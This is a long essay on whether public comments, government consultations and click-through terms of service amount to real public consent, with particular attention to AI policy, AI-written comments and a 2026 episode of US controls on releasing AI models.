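Agencies occasionally receive hundreds of thousands of comments on a proposed rule, and officials sometimes quote the totals as if they came from a poll. In 2015 Gina McCarthy, who ran the EPA, testified to the Senate that 87.1 percent of the more than one million comments on the Waters of the United States rule supported it. The rule defined the waters that the Clean Water Act protects. Soon afterwards the EPA issued a final rule in line with what most commenters wanted.

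Rachel Potter's *More than spam?* (Brookings, 2017) attributes about 90 percent of those comments to mass campaigns, in which an organisation writes a letter and its supporters send identical or nearly identical copies. Devin Judge-Lord's chapter *Policy Influence* traces 943,931 comments on the rule to one coalition of fifteen environmental groups. Unlike people in a random poll sample, commenters choose themselves, often because a group has emailed them, so McCarthy's percentage mostly reflects how many supporters each side could reach rather than the views of the whole population. Even a million people would have been only about one in three hundred Americans.

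Campaigns do bring in people agencies seldom hear from. Potter found that between 2007 and 2014 advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns on EPA proposals as industry did, the reverse of the usual pattern in lobbying. But Judge-Lord (2021), in *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*, found that just 100 organisations mobilised over 80 percent of the public comments in a large collection from 2005 to 2020. Most of these organisations leaned Democratic, and most commenters supported proposals under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump. Judge-Lord argues that the letter writers probably still represent the public better than the handful of insiders who usually take part. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the comments are a good measure of what the public wants.

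### Whether numbers change rules

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,049 mass campaigns on 22 EPA rules with a sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations. The EPA proposed the rules from 2012 onwards and finished them before Obama left office. The average campaign letter was 227 words long, and most senders simply stated whether they were for or against the rule.

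The EPA usually publishes a long document answering the comments on a rule, and researchers counted how often it mentioned each comment there. The agency mentioned 81 percent of the mass comment campaigns and 79 percent of the organisations' comments at least once. But it mentioned the average campaign three times and the average organisation's comment fourteen times. It cited one comment from a New Hampshire electricity company 154 times.

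Balla and colleagues compared each proposal with the final rule to see whether commenters got what they wanted. They looked at five points, such as how many businesses the rule covered, how strict its limits were and when it took effect. On average, the outcome matched organisations' requests on 42 percent of the points and campaigns' requests on 26 percent. Campaigns with many thousands of letters did no better than small ones.

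This comparison is rough, because most campaign letters asked only for a stricter or weaker rule. Environmental groups and their allies also ran most of the campaigns, while regulated companies wrote most of the detailed comments. The gap between campaigns and other comments was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for which side a commenter was on. Campaigns by environmental groups and their allies had the least success, even though Obama's EPA shared many of their aims. They got what they asked for on 16 percent of the points, compared with 39 percent for campaigns by regulated businesses.

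Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with lawyers' comments, since the same organisation often sends both. On the Waters of the United States rule, for example, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed a 69-page technical comment for itself and five allies, and also gathered 108,076 letters. Judge-Lord thinks the letters are meant to add political weight to the technical comment, so the right comparison is between coalitions that mobilise the public and those that do not.

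Judge-Lord therefore grouped the commenters on a random sample of rules into coalitions, and had assistants score how far each coalition got what it wanted, from −2 to 2. There was still little evidence that campaigns helped. The strongest predictor was whether a coalition supported the agency's proposal, and those that did scored about 1.5 points higher. The Waters of the United States coalition scored 1 with nearly a million letters, and a coalition of three environmental groups scored 1 on an air pollution rule without any. The sample was small, and Judge-Lord notes that officials may foresee a campaign and write a proposal to suit it, so its influence would not show up as a change.

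Campaigns might also work through Congress. According to Judge-Lord's summary, coalitions did better when more legislators supported them, but in the model that tests this, each extra legislator added only 0.008 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) looked for an effect of public opinion by splitting EPA proposals into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and using AI to match about 70,000 comments to them. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents, which makes the comparison less clear. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, and most of the EPA's revisions were to the rest.

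The number of comments does seem to matter occasionally. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, proposed letting internet providers charge more for faster access, and changed the proposal after many campaigns against it. Officials also cite comment totals to defend their rules politically. Potter quotes an EPA official who told a House committee in 2011 that over 800,000 comments supported a clean air rule. About two-thirds of those comments came from campaigns.

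The law professor Nina Mendelson thinks agencies should give such comments more weight. Congress often leaves agencies to settle questions of value, and on those questions a comment can be relevant without containing any data. Balla and colleagues recount one of her examples, a National Park Service proposal to allow jet skis in some waters. Thousands of people objected, but when the agency announced the final rule, it did not engage with the many comments opposing all jet ski access. Engineers have no special insight into how quiet a park should be, so the objectors' views deserved an answer. The agency could have given one without counting letters. Counting them would favor groups with long mailing lists and people who submit comments under invented names.

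### Fabricated comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that about 18 million of them were fake.

Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that James found Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments. The campaign hired six marketing companies to collect comments by offering people prizes such as gift cards, but the companies instead fabricated responses using real consumers' names without their consent. According to Fortune (2021), internal documents showed that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual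 cover" for the repeal.

Some fake comments supported net neutrality too. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. James found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud. BuzzFeed News's *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reported that one advertising company had fabricated nearly all its records of consent in at least three other advocacy campaigns.

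Pennsylvania's attorney general urged the FCC to halt the repeal because of the stolen identities, but the commission went ahead in December 2017. Unusually, it cited individual comments by number in its responses. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten years of federal comments, reports that a researcher later recovered about 1,200 links between those responses and particular comments.

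*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, agrees that agencies should try to weed out fake comments, but calls the alarm over them overwrought and attributes it to a misunderstanding of rulemaking. Defenders of rulemaking say that it does not exist to count votes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the fraud must have decided the outcome, but it also means that the 22 million comments would not have measured public will even if all had been genuine.

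### Comments that AI writes

The reply holds only if the volume of comments doesn't sway officials. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for over 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, an unusually high number, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. The Los Angeles Times, in a story carried by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns.

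Agency staff grew suspicious of the emails' wording and metadata, and contacted about 175 of the senders. Planning Magazine reported that only five replied, and three of them denied sending a comment. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and the agency has not definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails. State legislators have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Nobody has shown that the emails changed a vote, but the board would have tied if one member of the majority had voted the other way.

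AI-written comments also tend to differ in content from human ones. Spangher and colleagues gave several language models the text of proposed rules from 558 proceedings, asked them for comments, and compared these with the comments people had sent. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim that a real commenter had made. The models opposed a proposal outright in 5 percent of their claims, compared with 30 percent of people's claims. They also wrote far more about procedure and less about values or personal experience. Most models agreed more often with government bodies and industry than with labour unions, and telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter did not fix this. The newest model in the test, GPT-5, was over a year old when the study appeared, so current models may do better. Still, an agency that took such comments for public opinion would greatly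 underestimate opposition.

### Software that reads comments

Agencies have also started using AI to help analyse the comments they receive. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report doing so, and the British government has a tool called Consult for sorting responses to its consultations. In 2024, *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* noted that ministers had promoted this use of AI more than researchers had, and that few results were available. Researchers have since published accuracy figures for tools built for their own studies, but those tools may perform differently from the ones agencies use.

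Fan and Yao checked their AI matching against their own reading of 100 pairs of comments and obligations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AI scored 0.82 against the human readers on whether a comment addressed an obligation, and about 0.70 on whether the commenter supported or opposed the obligation. The human readers scored 1 and 0.95 with each other on the same questions. A simpler program, which compared the wording of the proposed and final rules, scored 0.14 at telling editorial changes from substantive ones. It often treated a change as minor when the new wording altered what a company had to do.

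People who checked 50 results from each of eleven steps in Spangher's study agreed with the software 95 percent of the time. But only about 71 percent of the comments could be analyzed, because some government records were inaccessible and some files were unreadable. The software linked about 18 percent of all comments to an agency response. When the researchers grouped near-identical comments, between 27 and 87 percent of the groups had a response, depending on the agency.

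Spangher and colleagues are more optimistic than Balla and colleagues about commenters' influence. When they linked a comment to a provision the agency had modified, the final rule adopted the commenter's wording about 11 percent of the time. For comments linked to newly added provisions, the figure was 26 percent. These figures cover only comments linked to text that changed, so they are a poor guide to a typical commenter's chances.

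Sorting can also exclude people before any AI reads their comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in comments on federal AI proceedings, excluded every comment shorter than two pages because short comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had written about 80 percent of the 10,452 excluded comments. The filter makes sense for a study of citations, but an agency that used it would miss thousands of people.

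### Helping people write better comments

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes using AI at every stage of the process. As an example of the current system, Caputo cites the EPA's recent change to its limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would publish a plain explanation of each proposed rule and offer a chatbot that answers questions about it, citing the documents behind each answer. Another tool would ask people how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer, then help them put this in terms the agency has to address. People could still write freely instead. Software would group the comments by issue, and the agency would answer each group and disclose how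 much weight it gave to different kinds of comment. The agency would count form letters as a sign of public concern, but not as independent technical evidence.

Caputo recognises that an agency could slant the chatbot towards its own plan. Under the proposal, agencies would therefore have to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, outside reviewers would check samples of the chatbot's answers, and people could sue over bias. To keep out fake comments, Caputo suggests confirming that each one comes from a real person. This would have to include contacting the person named on the comment, because many fake net neutrality comments used real people's names.

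The proposal would probably help most by making rules easier to understand. Someone could ask what a 200-page rule means for their job and get an answer in minutes, though they would still have to find out that the rule existed. Caputo thinks current models can already do this, but the evidence cited includes a medical study on simplifying hospital discharge summaries, which are quite different from rules.

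It is less clear that people would gain influence. Fan and Yao think the main inequality is in who has the resources to find and contest a particular obligation, and Caputo's tools address that inequality. But agencies settle much of a rule before they publish it, and the EPA made most of its revisions to obligations that nobody had commented on. Companies will also buy better tools than the public gets. Caputo accepts this but expects ordinary people to gain more, because companies already comment well.

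The tools could also change the meaning of people's comments. If the tools had the tendencies that Spangher and colleagues found, a worker who wanted to reject a rule might instead propose a procedural amendment to it. A tool that starts from the worker's own objection might avoid this, but Caputo admits that it could still force people's concerns into set categories.

Even a perfect version would not let the public refuse a rule, and Caputo does not claim it would. Some rules depend on value choices, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access. Caputo argues that these choices need democratic approval, which no technical system can provide, and that AI should only make them clear enough for democratic institutions to judge.

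## What happened when governments asked the public about AI

No US agency licenses the release of general-purpose AI models, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that contain them. Agencies that want the public's views on AI therefore usually publish a request for information, which proposes no rule and does not require the agency to respond to comments. A court refused to enforce the FDA's smoked fish rule because the agency had ignored a serious objection, but the court would have had nothing to review if the FDA had only asked for information.

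US agencies often use requests for information to ask the public about AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued one in February 2025 for a national AI plan, and another that September to ask which federal rules hold AI back. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The wording of a request can limit the replies. In its September request, OSTP (2025) asked for views on the reforms "necessary to promote AI innovation and adoption", which gave people who wanted slower adoption little to respond to.

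### What changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the federal government began to control some releases anyway. In April Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement was to be voluntary, and according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

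Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and reportedly gave it as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

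Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that officials had not simply singled out Anthropic. OpenAI got clearance for a general release in July. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

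Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that Congress never explicitly gave the president this power, and that nobody outside can see how he uses it. Senators were considering a remedy in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models.

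Developers still do not legally need a licence, but the largest have reason to wait for approval, so somebody can now refuse a deployment. An elected president can claim to refuse on the public's behalf, much as a legislature can. But disclosure is the first condition of consent, and people cannot judge how their representative uses a power when he keeps the standards secret. The public had no chance to comment on the framework or the export order, so the 2025 consultations remain the main times the federal government asked Americans at large about AI.

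### Ten thousand replies to the White House

The largest of these consultations was about the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in his first week back in office. It ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025. According to NITRD, the federal computing research office that helped run it, the plan would set out what the country needed to do "to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". People could comment on how to reach that goal, which the president had already chosen.

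OSTP received 10,068 responses and published them on 24 April. Its director, Michael Kratsios, said in a White House statement that the volume "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". Officials also planned to use the responses when updating the government's AI research strategy, although people had written them for another purpose (NITRD, 2025).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, used AI to sort the responses. Its analysis, *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), found that 9,313 of them, or 93 percent, came from individuals. About 40 percent of these people gave no name or an obvious pseudonym. Over 90 percent of the individual responses were extremely short, negative and, in IFP's judgement, without substance. Around 95 percent concerned copyright, and many discussed the effects on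 artists.

IFP extracted 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 responses by organisations. Of these, 1,129 dealt with infrastructure, such as power lines and data centres, and 605 with gathering evidence about AI's risks. The companies building the most advanced models wrote mainly about infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risk.

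For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 responses closely and had a language model classify the rest. Companies disagreed about regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Google all wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Venture capital firms went further, and one called compulsory assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups". IBM and Microsoft preferred voluntary standards, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to require tests for national security risks. Civil rights groups asked for bias audits and a way for people to get redress for harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public notice and comment when agencies acquire AI, which would narrow the exception for contracts.

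The two teams disagreed about which responses counted. IFP's figures imply that more than 8,000 had no substance, whereas Carvão and colleagues set aside 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of these said that AI "has no place in the future of America" and called it a scam. The researchers said they needed constructive suggestions, which is reasonable for a study of policy ideas. In a test of consent, though, that comment would be one of the clearest answers, because its writer refused. The software also kept 463 brief responses that it could not fully classify, many of which called for strict regulation or a halt to AI development.

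### What the plan took up

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with responses from 755 organisations. The table combines the IAPP's findings with the positions that Carvão and colleagues recorded.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google and many others | Included it |
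| More electricity and data centres | Most large technology companies and many other organisations | Included it, and promised to loosen environmental rules |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms | Went part of the way, by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Protection against the use of copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals and numerous organisations | Did not mention copyright |
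| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Left it out |
| Safeguards on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Left them out, apart from some work for NIST |

The plan also included things that few people had requested. Only a few organisations had prioritised "woke AI", meaning models with a supposed left-wing bias, but it became a major theme and was the subject of its own executive order. The plan also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations and orders, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

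None of this proves that the responses changed the plan. The administration was already promoting data centres before the plan, so it may have agreed with industry without being persuaded by it. The IAPP lists the pressure on state laws among the plan's new ideas, although several of the largest companies had asked for a federal override. In ordinary rulemaking, a researcher can compare the proposal with the final rule and read the agency's answers to objections. OSTP published no draft and did not have to answer the responses, so outsiders can only look for similarities between the responses and the plan.

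Copyright is the clearest case of a request that the government did not act on. Trump did respond to it in his speech launching the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation, and some of the organisations agreed with him. But the plan does not mention that copyright was the main concern of nearly all the individuals who wrote in.

### How much 10,068 comments say about public opinion

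Carvão and colleagues described the responses as "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". A formula published in 2018 by Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, shows why a large number of volunteers does not justify that description. When people choose for themselves whether to respond, the gap between the average opinion of those who respond and the average of the whole population is:

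gap = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who respond, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people differ. ρ is the correlation between responding and holding a particular opinion, and it is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to respond. Since N appears in the formula, a fixed number of volunteers gives a less accurate estimate as the population grows, unless ρ shrinks enough to offset the growth.

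The same formula shows how many randomly chosen people would give an estimate of similar quality. A random sample of m people typically misses the true average by about σ / √m. Setting the two errors equal and solving for m gives:

m = n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

The United States has about 267 million adults. Suppose ρ is 0.005, roughly what Meng estimated when he compared a large survey from the 2016 presidential election with the votes for Trump. Then m is 10,068 divided by about 6,675, which is 1.5. As a measure of public opinion, the 10,068 comments would be about as accurate as a random sample of one or two people.

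When almost nobody responds, even a correlation of 0.005 between people's opinions and whether they comment can heavily skew the comments. If Americans were evenly split on a question about AI, a correlation of that size would produce comments running about 91 to 9 in favour of one side. That would happen if people on that side were ten times as likely to write in, which is plausible for illustrators who fear for their income. If they were only twice as likely, the comments would split two to one and be about as accurate as a random sample of nine people.

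These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured ρ for the Action Plan, and the request was not a single yes-or-no question put to everyone. Some of the writers may not have been American adults, or may have written more than once. But the calculation shows that a modest difference in willingness to write is enough to make the totals useless as a poll. This is true whether officials cite the number of comments as evidence of support or campaigners cite it as evidence of opposition.

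Defenders of consultation can reply, as defenders of rulemaking do, that governments want arguments and don't need a representative sample. That fits the 4,784 recommendations well. But a consultation should then be judged on whether the government shows how it assessed the arguments. The artists who wrote in argued that companies had taken their work without permission and were using it to compete with them. Whether or not they were right, a single good statement of that argument deserved a reply in the plan.

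### Three governments and what they did with the answers

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how three governments handled the replies to AI consultations in 2023 and 2024. To describe how much influence each gave the public, they used a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, a body for people who run such exercises. Its five levels are:

- Inform: the government gives people balanced information.
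- Consult: it asks for their feedback on its analysis or its options.
- Involve: it works with them throughout, so that their concerns shape the options.
- Collaborate: it develops the options and picks the preferred one in partnership with them.
- Empower: it leaves the final decision to them, and promises "We will implement what you decide."

Only the last level gives the public itself the power to permit or refuse something. Lower levels can still contribute to consent when an elected body makes the decision, because people can inform their representatives. Aaronson and Moreno added two steps after "consult" to record whether a government acknowledged the comments and whether it responded to them.

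In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms policy, asked the public whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers that allow anyone to run or modify a model on their own computers. The request had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and stayed open for five weeks. It received 326 comments, 74 percent of them from individuals. Many people answered only a few of the questions, and some seemed confused by them.

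In its report that July, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, as many commenters wanted. Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in the report to show how the comments had influenced it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, use the same process as an example of how to keep policymaking public. Mulligan was a senior White House technology official at the time. Both assessments can be right, because NTIA let anyone comment and published the comments but did not explain what it had learned from them.

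Colombia's science ministry opened a nine-day public consultation on its draft plan for ethical AI in January 2024. It had released the draft two days earlier but did not attach it to the announcement, and one participant complained that it was hard to find. Seventy-three people responded, more than half of them academics. The ministry published the final plan six days after the deadline. It told the researchers Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the responses and used them to refine the plan, but the two found that the final plan had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked.

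Australia made more effort to consult the public. Its industry department published a discussion paper in June 2023, took submissions for two months and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants, as well as eleven smaller meetings. It received 510 submissions and published 447 of them. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may have encouraged people to take part. During the consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. In January 2024 the department described what people had said and how it would respond, citing individual submissions. It also set up a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards.

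Aaronson and Moreno still place all three governments at the same point on their scale, judging that each informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but none was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which could connect at least one decision to what people had told it. They make a stronger case that none of the three tried hard to reach people who do not read government websites. Fewer than one person in ten thousand took part in each country.

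Many people seem to doubt that governments act on consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 percent of people, on average across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation. Rose, who worked on public engagement at Meta, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that officials and companies saw many of the early attempts to involve the public in AI policy as "nice to have" and kept them away from the main decisions.

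### Canada's sprint and Britain's retreat

In October 2025 Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, held what he called a 30-day national sprint to gather ideas for a new AI strategy. He appointed a task force, drawn largely from industry and universities, and opened an online questionnaire to everyone. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded, far more than Australia had attracted in two months. Many asked for binding rules and worried about jobs, privacy and the environment.

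More than a hundred civil society groups and academics objected that a month was too short and that the task force leaned towards business. Some organised a rival "People's Consultation". The government sorted the official responses with several AI models and published a summary in February 2026. This was more than the Action Plan's respondents received, but it did not commit the government to anything people had said. Using the models also raised the difficulty the American researchers had faced in deciding how to treat someone who simply did not want the technology.

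In December 2024, the British government asked how the law should treat AI developers who train models on vast numbers of copyrighted books, songs and pictures. Ministers set out four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, let developers copy freely, or let them copy unless the owner had opted out. They said they preferred the opt-out, combined with a duty on developers to be more open about their training data.

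More than 11,500 responses arrived in ten weeks. Of the people who used the online form, 88 percent wanted licences in every case and 3 percent supported the government's preferred option. Meng's formula applies to these figures too. Writers, musicians and photographers had the strongest reason to respond because they had the most to lose, so the 3 percent is a poor estimate of what Britons in general thought. The figure was still awkward for ministers, because they had named a preferred option that people could explicitly reject. The Action Plan request had contained no proposal that specific.

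Pressure also came from outside the consultation. More than a thousand musicians released an album of near silence in protest, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose the works they had used. The elected House of Commons removed those amendments, but the Act that passed in June 2025 required the government to report on copyright and AI within nine months. In their March 2026 report, ministers no longer favoured the opt-out and did not propose a new law to replace it.

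The British case came closer to a public refusal than the American, Australian, Colombian or Canadian ones. The government dropped its preferred plan after most respondents opposed it, and Parliament had required it to report back. But ministers could lawfully have gone ahead, and they remained free to revive the plan later. Their decision also covered only the copying of works for training, so British companies and public bodies could still deploy models already trained abroad.

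## Terms of service and the limits of agreement by click

Governments that consulted people on AI asked for their opinions but made the decisions themselves. Companies seem to ask for more, since their terms of service come with an "I agree" button, which nearly everyone who wants the product presses. People don't agree to anything when they comment on a rule or read a system card, so terms of service are the natural place to look for their consent to AI.

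### How a click becomes a contract

Lawyers call terms of service a contract of adhesion because the company writes every term and the customer can only accept or refuse the whole contract. Rakova, Shelby and Ma, in *Terms-we-Serve-with*, describe how little a customer now has to do to accept one. The textbook chapter *Consumer and Online Licensing* explains that software companies in the 1980s could not sign a paper licence with each of thousands of buyers. They instead announced that anyone who tore open the plastic wrapping accepted the licence inside (shrinkwrap). Online, a button marked "I agree" replaced the wrapping (clickwrap). Some websites then dropped the button and treated use of the site as agreement (browsewrap).

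Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer edition of a telephone directory on disc and resold the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. He could not have read the licence before paying, because it was inside the box. In the American case *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced it anyway, since Zeidenberg could have read it at home and returned the disc. Easterbrook also thought competition between sellers protected buyers better than judges could.

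Courts have been stricter about browsewrap. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that people could find only by scrolling past the download button. Judges now generally consider whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice and whether the user clearly signalled agreement. Clicking "Sign up" next to a visible link usually suffices, even if the user never opens the link. Faden and Beauchamp would call this effective consent, because it satisfies the institution's rules whether or not the person knowingly authorised anything.

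Companies can also change a contract after people have accepted it. In 2007 an appeals court held that new terms did not bind a telephone customer, Joe Douglas, whose provider had merely posted them on its website. Large companies therefore tend to promise some notice. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users outside most of Europe, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that would materially harm users. Other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them. Users who do not agree to a change "must stop using our Services".

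Many companies also use their terms to keep customers out of court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one customer at a time. Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. Few people would bring a case over $30, so California's courts often refused to enforce clauses that stopped customers with small claims from suing as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a federal arbitration law overrode California's rule.

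ChatGPT's users agree to arbitration and give up jury trials and class actions, even for disputes that arose before the terms existed. They can opt out of arbitration only by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Where the law allows it, OpenAI also limits its liability to each user to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. European residents have a separate contract, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*.

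### Blanket assent

Judges have long known that hardly anyone reads these contracts. The best-known reason for enforcing them anyway comes from Karl Llewellyn, the legal scholar who led the drafting of America's Uniform Commercial Code. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that a customer who signs a form specifically agrees to the few points the parties bargained over, such as the goods and the price, and to the general type of deal. The customer also gives "blanket assent" to the form's other terms, as long as they are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine the bargain.

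Llewellyn's defence has advantages. It does not assume that anyone has read the form, and it lets people buy things without hiring a lawyer. It explains why a ChatGPT subscriber who shares her password with ten friends can't complain when OpenAI closes the account. It also lets a judge refuse to enforce outrageous clauses against her. People also sometimes authorise others in general terms, as when a patient leaves every later decision to a doctor.

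The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Boilerplate* (2012) that people cannot consent to losing a right if they don't know that they have it or that a clause removes it. In her view, "blanket assent" is called agreement but isn't. If a court upholds an arbitration clause because the clause is fair, its fairness justifies the ruling, and the customer's supposed assent adds nothing. Deferring to a doctor is a poor comparison, because the patient knows she is deferring and the doctor has a duty to act in her interest. A company writing its own terms usually has no such duty.

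Radin was also concerned about scale. One customer who gives up the right to sue has made a private choice, but a company that puts the same clause in millions of contracts has in effect repealed part of the law for its customers. She wanted courts to consider how important the right is, how genuine the consent was and how many people lose the right. Llewellyn's defenders can answer that legislatures can ban clauses they dislike. The European Union did so in 1993, when it made unfair terms unenforceable against consumers who had not negotiated them. That is a good answer, but it makes the contract acceptable because of the legislature's limits rather than the customer's click.

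### How few people read the terms

Economists have a different defence of unread contracts, called the informed minority argument. If enough careful shoppers reject bad terms, and sellers can't tell them from careless ones, sellers will offer everybody decent terms. In a 1979 worked example by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tested whether an informed minority of shoppers reads software licences. It used records of every web page that a large panel of households visited in a month and how long they stayed on each. The final version of the study covered 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

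Bakos and colleagues then estimated whether so few readers could influence a seller. In the 2009 version, they compared the cost of offering one better term, on maintenance and support, with the cost of losing every shopper who had opened the licence. Losing those shoppers was cheaper, and probably would have been even with ten or a hundred times as many of them. The researchers did not conclude that the terms must be bad, because sellers may also worry about their reputations. People were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that they read more when they have some reason to be suspicious.

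*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that making licences more prominent attracted hardly any more readers, and that people who read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, by Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, recounts that the software company PC Pitstop once hid an offer of a reward in its licence, and that four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000.

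To measure whether people read online contracts, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, wrote one for a fictitious social network called NameDrop and invited 543 people to join. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* describes the participants as undergraduates and quotes a clause under which users "agree to immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Another clause covered sharing users' data with employers and the National Security Agency.

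About three-quarters of the students chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy, which would have taken about half an hour to read. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Of the students, 93 percent accepted the terms and 98 percent missed the absurd clauses. The few who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. Students may trust a university study more than a company, so the experiment may exaggerate people's carelessness. The software shoppers, however, were ordinary people making real decisions.

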